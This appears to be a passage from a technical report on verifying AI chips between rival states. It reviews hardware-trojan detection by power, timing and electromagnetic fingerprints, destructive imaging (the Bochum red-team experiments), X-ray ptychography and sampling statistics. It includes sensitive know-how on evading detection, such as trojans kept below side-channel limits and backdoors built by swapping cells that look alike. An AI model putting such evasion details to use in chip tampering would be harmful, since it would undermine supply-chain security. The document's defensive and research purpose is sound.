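A logic test reveals a trojan only if the inspectors happen to activate its trigger. But even an idle trojan's components draw a little current and slow the wires they connect to. In 2007 Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues, at IBM and Worcester Polytechnic Institute, proposed looking for trojans through side channels, physical by-products of computation such as power use, timing and radiation. They compared each chip's power use with that of chips from the same batch that inspectors had confirmed to be clean.

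### Building a fingerprint

*HOST Hardware Trojans III* (2017), a set of lecture slides from the University of New Mexico, explains the procedure. Inspectors choose a few chips, run the same inputs through each one and record its power use over time. They then take these chips apart layer by layer and compare them with the original masks. If the chips are clean, their recordings become the reference, or fingerprint. The inspectors then run the same inputs through the remaining chips and reject any whose recording doesn't fit.

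Fingerprinting lets inspectors use the results of a destructive check to test chips they leave intact. If a foundry alters one chip in a batch of 100, inspectors who take 20 apart have a 20% chance of finding it. With a fingerprint from those 20, they can also test the other 80, including the one that will go into the data centre.

Tehranipoor and Koushanfar (2010), in *A Survey of Hardware Trojan Taxonomy and Detection*, divide each recording into four parts. For chip *i* at time *t*, the measured power is

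*r*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*) = *p*(*t*) + *v*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*) + *e*(*t*) + *τ*(*t*),

where *p* is the power that the intended circuit uses in every chip, *v*<sub>*i*</sub> is the effect of small manufacturing differences, *e* is measurement noise and *τ* is the trojan's contribution.

Measurement noise changes each time, so inspectors can reduce it by averaging repeated measurements. The noise falls with the square root of the number of repeats. If it starts at 100 times the size of the trojan's signal, a million repeats bring it down to a tenth of the signal. Averaging doesn't reduce manufacturing variation, because a given chip differs from the others in the same way every time.

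### Separating a trojan from manufacturing variation

Clean chips tend to differ from one another in a few characteristic ways. For example, a chip with slightly leaky transistors uses more power throughout the recording. A trojan's power use usually follows a different pattern over time, which can reveal it.

Suppose the inspectors measure power at two moments. Each reading varies by 5% between clean chips, but the two readings rise and fall together, so the difference between them varies by only 0.1%. A trojan that adds 0.5% to one reading can't be seen in that reading alone, because it is only a tenth of the normal variation, but it is five times the normal variation in the difference between the readings.

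Agrawal and colleagues did this for whole recordings with a technique called the Karhunen–Loève expansion. It finds a set of independent patterns, *u*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>2</sub> and so on, that describe how the reference chips differ from their average recording *r̄*. It also calculates the variance *λ*<sub>*k*</sub> of the clean chips along each pattern. The inspectors can then give a new chip with recording *r* a score for each pattern:

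*z*<sub>*k*</sub> = *u*<sub>*k*</sub> · (*r* − *r̄*) / √*λ*<sub>*k*</sub>.

The dot means multiplying the two recordings moment by moment and adding the results, which is called a projection. A trojan changes the score by *u*<sub>*k*</sub> · *τ* / √*λ*<sub>*k*</sub>, so even a very small trojan can stand out along a pattern in which clean chips hardly vary. It stays hidden if its power use resembles ordinary variation.

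Inspectors need many reference chips to learn reliably how clean chips vary. Ten chips can differ from their average in at most nine independent ways, so if clean chips also vary in a tenth way, the inspectors could mistake that variation for a trojan.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the method on circuits for two encryption algorithms, AES and RSA. Some trojans counted clock cycles, and others compared data with a fixed value. The trojans took up 0.01% to 10% of the circuit, and the components' properties varied by up to 2%, 5% or 7.5%. According to UNM, the method could detect trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the circuit.

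All of these results came from simulations, which left out measurement noise because the researchers expected averaging to remove it. Jin and Makris (2008), in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint*, also warn that the method works best when the trojan is relatively large and the variation is low. They thought that small trojans in complicated chips would escape it.

### Timing fingerprints

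Jin and Makris measured how long signals take to pass through the chip. A four-gate trojan adds almost nothing to a chip's total power use, but one extra gate can noticeably delay a signal that passes through only 20 others.

They simulated a DES encryption circuit the size of 3,147 simple gates and varied the delays of its components by up to 7.5%. Running 163 test patterns and timing all 64 outputs gave 10,432 delays per chip. For each output, they reduced the delays to three numbers, which made each chip a point in three-dimensional space, and drew the smallest convex shape enclosing the points of 990 clean chips. A new chip passed only if each of its 64 points was inside or near the shape for that output.

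The method detected all 600 chips that contained a small comparator, which made up 0.13% of the circuit. It detected only 36% of the 200 chips with a counter, although the counter was six times larger. The comparator put an extra gate in the signal's path, while the counter attached its input to an existing wire, which slowed the signal slightly.

The 100% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because Jin and Makris used all their clean chips to draw the shapes and didn't report how many new clean chips would fail. If 1% of clean chips fell outside each shape, and the 64 outputs were independent, 47% of clean chips would fail at least one comparison. In a real inspection, someone would also have to take apart the 990 reference chips.

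Inspectors can time a signal on a real chip with a second register that reads the same wire slightly earlier than the normal one. They move the second reading earlier in small steps until the two registers disagree, which shows when the signal arrived. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar point out that a modern chip can have millions of signal paths, too many to measure all of them.

### Electromagnetic fingerprints and dormant trojans

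A dormant trojan can still affect a chip's power use and timing. Its gates leak some current even when not switching. Its trigger has to monitor the rest of the chip, so parts of it may switch whenever the monitored wires do. The connections also slow those wires, which UNM's *HOST Hardware Trojans II* (2018) calls an observer effect. The payload can also slow a wire if the trojan's output passes through a gate in that wire's path.

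Inspectors can partly separate the leakage from the switching by changing the clock speed. In simplified form, a chip's power use is

*P* = *afN* + *I*<sub>leak</sub>*V*,

where *f* is the clock frequency, *N* is the amount of switching per cycle, *a* is the energy of one switch, *I*<sub>leak</sub> is the leakage current and *V* is the supply voltage. Slowing the clock shrinks the first term and leaves the second. Unfortunately, leakage also varies between clean chips and between regions of the same chip, so a small trojan can still get lost in it.

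Measurements from outside the chip also blur brief events. *Creating a Backscattering Side Channel to Enable Detection of Dormant Hardware Trojans* (Nguyen, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) explains that the capacitors that steady a chip's power supply smooth out the short bursts of current from a trojan's trigger. An antenna can pick up faster changes from the chip's electromagnetic field, but it also picks up interference.

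Nguyen and colleagues instead aimed a radio signal at the chip and measured its reflection. Transistors that are on conduct differently from those that are off, which changes how the chip reflects the signal. The reflection depends on the circuit's state at that moment, whereas ordinary electromagnetic measurements mainly show changes in current. Inspectors can also strengthen the signal and choose a frequency that avoids interference.

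Nguyen and colleagues trained their detector on one FPGA board and tested it on nine others. It recognised a dormant trojan in every measurement of an altered circuit and raised no false alarms. They also found that detection depended mostly on the size of the trigger, because a dormant payload does very little. Tests on real boards are better evidence than a simulation, but these covered only certain benchmark trojans. An FPGA's user can't add a capacitor like A2's, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would find one.

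### How small is too small

Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues (2015), in *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST*, say side-channel analysis typically finds a trojan only if it is no more than 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the chip. The limit is therefore roughly 0.1% to 0.01% of the chip, depending on the chip, the variation and the equipment. The two circuits in the Illinois processor, at 0.05% and 0.08%, fall within this range. A2's smaller trigger is far below it, at about 0.0006% of its chip. The trigger also delays its wire by only 1.2 picoseconds, a twentieth of the resolution of one on-chip timer that UNM describes.

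Dubrova and colleagues argue that Becker's altered random number generator would escape too, because its few altered transistors barely change the chip's side channels.

A small verification chip is much easier to check than an AI chip. In a chip of a million gates, 0.01% is 100 gates, but 0.01% of an AI chip with 80 billion transistors is 8 million transistors, more than twice as many as Intel's first Pentium processor had.

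Inspectors can make a trojan easier to detect by keeping most of the chip idle while they exercise one region. If only a tenth of the chip is switching, an active trojan's share of the switching power grows tenfold. Designers can also add flip-flops that make rarely active wires switch more often. In an example from Tehranipoor and Koushanfar, a trojan gate then took an average of 30 clock cycles to switch, down from 256. A trojan might stop switching whenever the chip enters test mode, so inspectors should also take measurements during normal operation.

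### When every chip has the same trojan

A chip known to be clean is called a golden reference. If the reference chips contain the same trojan as the chips under test, subtracting one recording from the other removes it:

(*p* + *v*<sub>*i*</sub> + *τ*) − (*p* + *v̄* + *τ*) = *v*<sub>*i*</sub> − *v̄*,

where *v̄* is the average variation of the reference chips. Better instruments don't help, because the trojan's signal is no longer in the result.

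One method in Tehranipoor and Koushanfar's survey tests several randomly chosen chips and treats them as clean if their results agree. This assumes that the attacker altered only some of the chips. But a foundry normally uses the same masks for all chips of one type, so altering all of them is easier than altering a few. A trojan in the vendor's design will also be in every chip.

In Agrawal's procedure, inspectors avoid part of this problem by taking the reference chips apart. They then depend on their images being good enough to reveal the trojan, and on the original design containing no backdoor.

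### Substitutes for a clean chip

Researchers have proposed several ways to do without a golden chip, but the inspectors still have to trust something else.

| What the inspectors compare the chip with | What they have to trust | Can it reveal a foundry's trojan in every chip? |
|---|---|---|
| A simulation of the design | The design and the data on how its components behave | Yes, if the simulation is accurate enough |
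| Other regions of the same chip | That the trojan affects the regions differently | Sometimes |
| Chips from another foundry | That the foundries aren't cooperating | Possibly, but the manufacturing processes differ |
| A prediction from test structures on the chip | The design, the simulation and the test structures | Yes, if the prediction is accurate enough |

**Simulation** works best if the inspectors first average their measurements over many chips. UNM describes a method that measures the same signal delay on each chip and corrects for known differences between chips. Random variation averages towards zero, but a trojan's effect remains because it is the same every time. If a delay varies by 5% between chips, its average over 100 chips varies by only 0.5%, so a trojan that adds 2% would stand out. Here, it helps the inspectors if every chip has the same trojan.

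The simulation needs data on each component's speed and power use, which usually comes from the foundry. A dishonest foundry could overstate a wire's normal delay by just enough to hide its trojan. The inspectors could check some of the data on simple test chips, but those would have to come from the same foundry.

**Comparing regions** works because manufacturing variation tends to affect neighbouring parts of a chip similarly. UNM reports an experiment on 45 chips that IBM made in a 65-nanometre process. The researchers measured leakage current at four power connections and plotted the readings against each other in pairs. Clean chips fell close to a line, and an artificial trojan near one connection moved the readings away from it. Correcting for differences in each chip's power wiring revealed more of the trojans.

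That experiment still used clean chips to set the limits, which was possible because the researchers could switch the artificial trojans off. Comparing identical blocks would need less outside information. The traffic-hashing chip might have several identical hashing circuits, so a trojan in one of them could stand out. But an attacker could alter all of them, and the chip might have only one signing circuit, with nothing to compare it to.

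**Using a second foundry** is difficult because the two foundries would use different standard cells and manufacturing processes, so clean chips of the same design would differ considerably in power use and timing. Those differences could easily be larger than a trojan's effect. Comparing the two chips' outputs would probably be more useful, although this again requires the trigger to fire.

**Test structures** are small, simple circuits that foundries use to check their manufacturing process. *Hardware Trojans in Wireless Cryptographic ICs*, a dissertation from the University of Texas at Dallas, proposes combining measurements of them with a trusted simulation. If the test structures show that a chip's transistors are 3% slow, for example, the simulation can predict what a clean chip with slow transistors would look like. The foundry also makes the test structures, so it could alter them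 to give a misleading prediction, but they are much simpler to inspect than the rest of the chip.

The dissertation deals with radio chips, whose signals are continuous and closely related, so a trojan is likely to disturb the relationships between them. The fingerprint of a large digital chip may be harder to predict this accurately.

### Recent tests without a design or a clean chip

A newer line of work treats the chip as a black box, meaning inspectors can give it inputs and measure it but don't know its design. Pintur tried two approaches in *Mitigating Hardware Trojan Risks in the Global IC Supply Chain*, a University of Waterloo master's thesis from November 2025. The first looked for trojans in bought-in circuits by loading them onto an FPGA, feeding them random inputs and monitoring their power use. An active trojan clearly changed the power use, but activating it with random inputs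 was impractical.

This is an advantage over logic testing only once the trigger has fired. A trojan that leaks a key through radio waves may leave every output correct even after it is triggered, so a logic test would miss it, but a power measurement could still reveal it.

Pintur's second approach doesn't need to activate the trojan. It uses ring oscillators, which are loops of gates that switch continuously at a speed that depends partly on the local power supply, which added circuitry can disturb. In tests on devices made in a 28-nanometre process, a network of these oscillators correctly classified every device as clean or altered. Pintur tested only one benchmark trojan this way, and the method still needs a reference. Dubrova and colleagues add that a hostile foundry could alter the detection circuits themselves.

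Tahghigh and Salmani (2026), in *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection*, look for trojans without a reference. They split a recording of the chip's electromagnetic emissions into short stretches, calculate the frequencies in each, and repeat this with stretches of different lengths. In clean circuits, the statistical structure of the results fluctuated as the length changed. An always-on trojan might make it steadier by repeating the same activity whatever the rest of the chip is doing. But legitimate circuits such as clocks and counters also run constantly, so the method would need to distinguish them from a trojan.

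*Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026), by the same researchers, proposes detecting triggered trojans by searching a chip's emissions for rare, brief anomalies. Inspectors need no netlist, layout or clean chip. Tahghigh and Salmani convert each recording into an image that shows which frequencies are present at each moment, and software looks for unusual features in it. Because the software compares the chip with its own behaviour at other times, this could expose a trojan that every chip shares, but only if the trojan becomes active during the recording.

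### If one state supplies the chips and the reference

Suppose the prover's state makes the traffic-hashing chip and gives the verifier 50 sample chips that it says are clean. If the samples contain the same trojan as the installed chip, the comparison will always find a match, which would show only that the chips are alike.

The vendor could also cheat with clean samples by choosing ones that differ from one another more than usual. In the earlier example, the difference between two readings varied by 0.1% among clean chips, so a trojan that added 0.5% was easy to see. If the vendor supplied samples in which the difference varied by 0.5%, the same trojan would look like normal variation.

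The verifier can prevent this by choosing the reference chips at random from the delivered batch, after the vendor has given up control of it. Both sides could then measure the chips together and take them apart. This procedure can expose a chip that someone altered or swapped in transit, and possibly a trojan that the foundry added to the whole batch. A trojan in the design would still go undetected, so the inspectors need to examine the design first. They could also use the design to simulate what the average chip should look like.

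A commentary on A2 in Communications of the ACM suggests that a third party trusted by both the foundry and its customers could monitor the foundry, and compares this to verifying nuclear treaties. A third party could also keep the reference chips. Both states would have to believe the third party was independent, as Crypto AG's customers wrongly believed of their Swiss supplier. The jointly sealed chips suggested earlier for settling disputes could serve as the references instead, which would require less trust in anyone else.

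Fingerprinting also puts the chip's signing key at risk, because equipment that can detect a small trojan may also be able to extract the key. Skorobogatov and Woods, for example, used tiny differences in power use to recover the hidden key in the Actel chip. As with logic tests, inspectors should measure the chip before it has a key. If they want to check it again after it has been in service, the chip should erase its key first and generate a new one afterwards.

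## Taking chips apart: the Bochum imaging experiments from 90 to 28 nanometres

Inspectors can trust a power or timing fingerprint only if they have taken apart the reference chips behind it and found them clean. So they need to know how reliably a microscope can reveal a few altered gates among millions. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested this in Bochum, Germany, on four real chips. A red team planted changes for a blue team to find.

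The blue team compared each chip with its layout instead of with another chip, so it needed no golden reference and could find a trojan that the foundry had built into every chip of a batch. But the layout then has to be trustworthy, and Puschner and colleagues assume that it contains no backdoors and that any tampering happens during manufacturing or transport.

### Forty changes among 3.4 million cells

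Moos had designed the four chips as part of his doctoral research, and foundries had made them in 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) explains that the red team couldn't add circuits to finished chips, so it changed the layouts instead. It made ten changes per chip at random positions. In four of them, it replaced a logic gate in the layout with an empty filler cell, so the chip appeared to contain an extra gate. In the other six, it replaced a gate in the layout with a different one, so the chip appeared to contain a substitute.

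The blue team didn't know where the changes were. Standard cells lie underneath a chip's wiring, so the team reached them from the back. It milled away most of the silicon, etched off more with choline hydroxide, and photographed the exposed cells with a scanning electron microscope.

Software then joined several thousand images into one picture and aligned it with the layout. Small errors in joining the images had distorted the picture into a slight trapezoid, so the software corrected the perspective before cutting out each cell.

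The software looked for added cells by checking for vias in the places where the layout showed filler. Vias are small vertical metal connections that appear as bright spots, and logic cells need them but filler cells don't. The software looked for replaced cells by comparing each cell with another that had the same label in the layout, and flagged any that looked different. For cells that were hard to tell apart, it also compared the pattern of vias alone.

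| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms, added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| False alarms, replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Imaging time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
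| Computing time (hours) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. It also raised 517 false alarms, or about one for every 6,600 cells. At a minute each, a person would need about nine hours to check them all, compared with 146 hours for the imaging.

Dust and debris affected 161 cells and caused some of the false alarms. On the 28-nanometre chip, a single speck or hair can cover a whole row of cells. Inspectors should treat covered cells as unchecked and look at the same place on another chip.

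The blue team found four extra gates among 1.47 million, although Yang and colleagues, who built the A2 trojan, had doubted that anyone looking at a chip would notice one among 100,000. A2's trigger is about as big as a large standard cell and needs connections to the rest of the chip, so this kind of search would probably flag it too.

The results for replaced cells are less certain, because the red team made only 24 such changes. A method that missed 15% of replacements would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of finding all 18 on the three older chips. The true detection rate at 28 nanometres is even less certain, because there were only six replacements to find, of which three were found.

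Inspectors need to find only one altered cell to reject a chip. A trojan the size of the first Illinois circuit, with 959 gates, would therefore have almost no chance of escaping detection. But if inspectors find each replaced cell half the time, a trojan made from three replacements escapes one time in eight.

### What imaging from the back leaves out

The Bochum images cover the cells but not the layers of wiring above them. A foundry that connected existing gates differently, without adding or replacing any, could pass this inspection. Inspectors would have to remove and photograph the wiring layers one at a time to check them.

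Comparing cells with the same label would also miss a change that the foundry made to every copy of a cell, because the copies would still match one another. To catch such a change, inspectors would have to compare at least one copy of each of the library's few hundred cell types with its agreed drawing. The images also don't show changed dopants like those in the altered random number generator, and detecting these requires a different imaging method.

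The software needs only the position, size and label of each cell, so the vendor could let inspectors check the cells without handing over the full layout. The vendor would still have to disclose the wiring before inspectors could check it.

### Cells that look the same from the back

Ruhr University Bochum suggested that better microscopes, a clean room and improved software might catch the changes the blue team had missed. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy et al., 2026) used the published images to find out whether the team missed those changes because of the images or because of the cells themselves.

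The researchers first reduced the effect of poor images. For each type of cell, their software aligned 50 random examples and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, which removed errors such as a bright speck in one image. This produced a clean map of the vias' actual positions in that type of cell.

They then compared the maps of all cells that had the same width but different functions. A cell of another width would not fit into the same space, and swapping two cells with the same function would achieve nothing. Two vias match if the distance between them is less than half the smallest feature spacing of the process. If *m* vias match and *u* vias in either cell have no partner, the similarity score is

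*S* = *m* / (*m* + *u*).

In one of the paper's examples, two OR gates have 12 matching vias and four unmatched ones, so the score is 12/16, or 0.75. A score of 1 means the via patterns are identical.

Dorschel and colleagues also repeated the blue team's search for replaced cells. Their software flagged a cell if its vias matched another cell type clearly better than the type named in the layout.

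| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity score | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Pairs with a score of 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Score of the tenth most similar pair | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Replaced cells found, new method | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| False alarms, new method | 30 | over 5,000 | 16 | 91 |
| False alarms, original method | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |

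The new method found all 24 replacements, including the three that the blue team had missed, so better software was enough to catch them in the old images. False alarms fell at 90 and 28 nanometres but rose slightly at 40. At 65 nanometres they rose to more than 5,000, because the software misclassified bright flaws in the images as vias. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using the two methods together, since they tend to fail for different reasons.

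However, the red team had picked its replacements at random, whereas a real attacker would pick cells that look alike. Most of the pairs with identical vias have opposite functions, such as a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged, and an inverter, which flips it. Another pair is an XOR gate, which outputs 1 if its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 if they are the same. In the 40-nanometre library, the pair with identical vias is a cell that always supplies a 1 and a cell that always supplies a 0.

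Sharper images of the same kind would not tell these pairs apart, because their vias are in the same places. Dorschel and colleagues expect that imaging the lowest layer of wiring from the front would help little either. Imaging the dopants might distinguish some pairs, but doing that across a whole chip would be expensive.

The 28-nanometre library is clearly the worst of the four, and Dorschel and colleagues predict that newer processes will be worse still. This is plausible, since smaller cells leave less freedom in placing the vias. But they examined only one library for each process, so part of the jump at 28 nanometres could be peculiar to that library.

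### A backdoor made by swapping two cells

To find out what an attacker could do with such pairs, Dorschel and colleagues designed two versions of Ibex, a small open-source processor. Ibex checks whether a program has permission before letting it perform actions such as reading protected memory. They made this check succeed every time without moving any wires. The 28-nanometre version took swaps between inverters and buffers in two places, and the 65-nanometre version took three swaps between XNOR and XOR gates.

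The researchers tested the layouts in simulation but never had the altered chips made, so their claim that an inspector could not see the swaps rests on images of the same cells in the four Bochum chips. The claim is more convincing for the 28-nanometre version. No pair in the 65-nanometre library scored exactly 1, and for eight of its ten most similar pairs the new method missed about a fifth of swaps or fewer, so an inspector would have a fair chance of noticing at least one of three swaps.

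The attacker wouldn't need the foundry's cooperation. Anyone who could edit the layout file on its way to the foundry, or on the foundry's own computers, could make the swaps before the foundry made the masks. The foundry would then process the altered file as usual, and nobody would have to approve a change to existing masks. If the designers sign the file and the foundry checks the signature just before it makes the masks, an outsider can't do this, although a dishonest foundry still can.

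This backdoor has no trigger, so any test program that tried to read protected memory would succeed and reveal the backdoor. Dorschel and colleagues note that a version with a trigger would need many more swaps, and each additional swap gives inspectors another chance to detect the change if the cells are not identical.

In the traffic-hashing chip, a swap inside the hashing circuit would produce wrong hashes, which an ordinary logic test would catch. The attacker would do better to target a check that rarely blocks anything, such as the one that rejects unsigned firmware or keeps the test port closed. Inspectors should therefore test that the chip blocks everything it should, as well as testing all its normal functions.

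### Keeping look-alike cells out of the design

Designers can avoid the problem by not using the identical cells. The five identical pairs at 28 nanometres involve nine types of cell, because one type belongs to two pairs. Dorschel and colleagues told the design software not to use any of the nine and laid out the processor again. The new version grew by 0.013%, its timing worsened by 0.047%, and it used 0.022% more power.

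The ban has to cover both cells in each pair. If the designers gave up only the XNOR gate, the foundry could still substitute one for an XOR gate. If the design uses neither, the foundry can still build either one, but only in place of a cell that looks different. The designers lose little, because a library offers several sizes of the common gates and many ways to build the same function.

Inspectors have to compare the cells only once for each library, and they don't need a microscope if they have the vendor's or foundry's drawings. But a foundry could supply a false drawing that makes two identical cells look different, so inspectors should confirm the via positions on a real chip. Dorschel and colleagues also ask foundries to design future libraries in which no two cells share a via pattern.

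A hostile vendor wouldn't want to follow this rule, but it couldn't easily hide a violation, because the verifier can search the layout for banned cells in seconds and reject the design if it finds any. At 28 nanometres, the verifier might also want to ban the next five pairs, which score 0.99 and differ by about one via. Dorschel and colleagues didn't report how that would affect the design.

### Layouts with no room for extra circuits

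Another precaution is to pack the layout so tightly that the foundry has nowhere to add a trojan. Designers normally leave gaps between logic cells to make room for wires, and fill the gaps with cells that have no logical function. A foundry can remove these filler cells without affecting how the chip works, so they offer little protection.

*Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to test whether designers could make chip layouts harder to attack. Four competing teams, with 23 designers in total, rearranged layouts for a 7-nanometre process. Three attackers then tried to insert various trojans. The defenders spent about 3,240 hours and the attackers about 1,080.

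The rules barred both sides from relying on filler or spare cells, and the defenders' chips still had to meet every timing and manufacturing requirement. The attackers had the complete layout, the timing limits and a list of the registers that held sensitive data. They could insert trojans with engineering change orders, a standard technique for making small late changes to a finished layout, in which design software places and routes the new parts automatically.

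Even the best-protected layouts had some weaknesses that the attackers could exploit. Packing a layout tightly may slow an attack or limit its size, but a verifier shouldn't assume that a full layout is safe. Tight packing also doesn't protect against swapped cells or altered dopants, which take up no extra room.

The contest didn't test whether an inspector would later notice the trojans under a microscope. Filler is more useful on a chip that inspectors will image than it was in the contest. The blue team in Bochum found all 16 logic cells placed where the layout showed filler. If the foundry has to move cells to make room for a trojan, each moved cell will be out of place when inspectors compare the chip with its layout.

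### How many chips to destroy

Grinding down a chip destroys it, so inspectors have to judge the other chips from a random sample. The formula given earlier for random challenges to traffic records also gives the chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip.

| Share of chips altered | Samples needed for a 95% chance | Chance with 300 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | almost 100% |
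| 1 in 100 | 299 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 26% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3% |

These figures assume that inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. If they recognise only half, they need about twice as many samples, or 598 when one chip in a hundred is altered.

The replacement estimate quoted earlier implies a price of $30,000 per AI chip, so 299 samples would cost about $9 million and 29,956 would cost about $900 million. Testing about 300 chips out of 100,000 would probably expose a prover who had altered 1,000 of them, but would almost certainly miss a prover who had altered ten.

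If the foundry altered every chip through its masks, imaging one chip is enough to detect the change, provided it is visible in the images. To alter only some chips, the foundry would need a second set of masks or an accomplice to swap chips after production, so imaging many chips is mainly a defence against swapping.

For the traffic-hashing chip, sampling works much better if the parties also choose at random which unit to install, as suggested earlier to defend against interception. Suppose they order 100, install one and take 20 of the others apart. An attacker who alters only one chip has a 1% chance of having it installed. Altering more chips raises that chance but also makes it more likely that the parties examine an altered one. The attacker does best by altering four or five, and even then has only a 2% chance of getting an altered chip installed without detection.

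Taking apart all 99 remaining chips would lower this only to 1%, so a moderate sample gives most of the protection. At the blue team's speed, imaging the cells of 20 chips like its 28-nanometre one would take one microscope 30 days. Both sides would have to watch the draw and the installation, and make sure nobody replaced the chip later.

### The dispute over finished AI chips

Harack and colleagues doubt that anyone can verify an advanced chip after it has left the factory. Such a chip has tens of billions of transistors and dozens of layers, and they know of no way to image all of it without destroying it (the X-ray methods in the next section are an attempt to do so). They are also unsure whether even the destructive method would work on a whole chip. Because nobody can prove that two chips are identical, finding that a sample is clean doesn't guarantee that the rest are.

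Harack and colleagues make an exception for old, simple chips, which have much larger features that inspectors can image reliably. They therefore expect a trade-off between how well a chip performs and how easily others can check it. They suggest keeping the most advanced chips out of the part of the system that has to be trusted, unless rival states build them together.

Baker and colleagues are more hopeful, and propose taking apart a random sample of chips and speeding up the work in three ways. Inspectors could grind many copies of the chip down to different layers and image them at the same time. They could also image several samples of the same layer at once, or use machines with many electron beams, each imaging part of a single layer. Factories already use machines with 260,000 beams to write masks, although those machines draw patterns and don't image them.

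Baker and colleagues also suggest examining only the most important parts, such as the security module that holds the chip's key. In the Bochum experiments, the blue team needed about 37 hours per square millimetre at 28 nanometres. At that rate, one microscope would take 3.4 years to image just the layer of cells in an AI chip of 800 square millimetres, roughly the size of Nvidia's H100. A security module with a million cells would take about a day. Both estimates are too low for a real AI chip, whose smaller features require higher magnification.

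Imaging different layers on different copies has a drawback that Baker and colleagues don't discuss. If inspectors use 100 chips to image 100 layers, they get the equivalent of one full inspection, not 100. That is enough if the foundry has altered every chip through its masks. But if only 1% of the chips are altered and the change is visible in a single layer, the inspectors have a 1% chance of seeing it, because they image that layer on one chip. If they fully inspected all 100 chips, the chance would be 63%.

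Examining only the security module would not solve the decoy problem described earlier, because altered circuits elsewhere on the chip could send false data to an intact module. Inspectors would also have to examine every circuit that supplies the module with data, which could cover a large area on an AI chip.

The two groups disagree less than it seems. Harack and colleagues mostly consider complete chips and systems that a single altered chip could compromise. Baker and colleagues consider samples and selected parts, and they list delayering among the more technically ambitious measures. Both positions are consistent with imaging being a check on a foundry that alters all its chips, but a poor defence against a few altered AI chips among many thousands.

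The Bochum experiments suggest that inspectors can check chips far more complex than the old, simple ones Harack and colleagues had in mind. The blue team checked the 1.5 million cells of a 28-nanometre chip in less than two days of imaging and computing. It didn't check the wiring, so the practical limit for a complete inspection is still unknown. The traffic-hashing chip would probably fall within that limit if its designers chose an older process and banned look-alike cells.

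### Whether other laboratories can repeat the results

A state that accuses another of tampering will need its images and analysis to convince outsiders, so other laboratories must be able to reproduce its results. The field has a poor record on this. The review *SoK* (2026) covers 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, which means working out a chip's design from the finished product. Only 30 came with published data or software. The review team tried to reproduce the main results of those 30 and succeeded with seven, or 4% of the 187.

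The other 96% may still be right, since 157 of the papers had nothing to rerun and old research software often stops working for ordinary reasons. Even so, a verifier can't assume that its own laboratory will match a published detection rate. *SoK* recommends standard benchmarks, shared data and clearer laws, since researchers may face legal risks when they take apart other companies' chips.

The Bochum group published its images, reduced design files and software, which let Dorschel and colleagues find both the overlooked replacements and the look-alike cells. They ran their analysis on a laptop. The slowest step, locating the vias on the 28-nanometre chip, took 20 hours, and manual checks took another two to four hours. Two rival states could both analyse the same images cheaply, but they would have to take the pictures together or each image their own samples.

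Inspectors with the agreed layout also have an easier task than most reverse engineers, because they only have to compare the images with it. Without a layout, they would have to reconstruct the netlist from the images and then work out what the circuit does. *A Review of IC Logical Reverse Engineering Techniques* (Xu, Franck and Pagliarini, 2026) describes how methods for this last step have progressed from manual work to graph theory and machine learning, and lists problems nobody has yet addressed.

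States could use the red team's method of changing the layout instead of the chip to measure how well their inspectors detect changes. Editing a file takes almost no effort, so each side could plant changes in some of the layouts it gives the other side's laboratory, including swaps between cells that look alike. If the laboratory finds all of 299 planted changes, the parties can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of changes of that kind.

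## Looking inside without destroying: X-ray imaging at the Swiss Light Source

A chip can't be installed after it has been ground down, and the Bochum team's images didn't cover the wiring. X-rays pass through silicon and metal, so in principle they can show every layer of an intact chip. Much of the leading work comes from the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI) in Switzerland. Its Swiss Light Source is a synchrotron, a machine that accelerates electrons almost to the speed of light and bends their path with magnets, which makes them give off very bright X-rays.

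### A microscope that calculates the image

No X-ray lens is good enough to show the smallest parts of a modern chip directly. Ptychography instead calculates the image from the way the chip scatters an X-ray beam. The beam has to be coherent, meaning that its waves are in step, as in a laser. Waves from different points in the chip reinforce one another in some directions and cancel in others, and a detector records the resulting diffraction pattern. *The Naked Chip* (Levi and Aeppli, 2022) compares this to shining light through a slit, which produces bright bands whose spacing depends on the slit's width. Two tiny objects inside the slit change the bands in a way that reveals where the objects are.

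The microscope moves the chip in small steps, so that each illuminated spot overlaps the ones around it. If *P* describes the beam, *O* the chip's effect on it and *r*<sub>*j*</sub> the chip's position at step *j*, the detector records

*I*<sub>*j*</sub> = |F[*P*(*r*) · *O*(*r* − *r*<sub>*j*</sub>)]|²,

where F is the Fourier transform, which calculates how the waves spread out and combine on their way to the detector. The detector measures only brightness, so it loses the phase, which is how far each wave has shifted relative to the others. To recover it, a computer starts with a guess at *O* and calculates the patterns that this guess would produce. It replaces their brightness with the measured values, works backwards to an improved guess, and repeats the process until one image fits every pattern. Each part of the chip appears in several overlapping patterns, so a wrong image is unlikely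 to fit them all.

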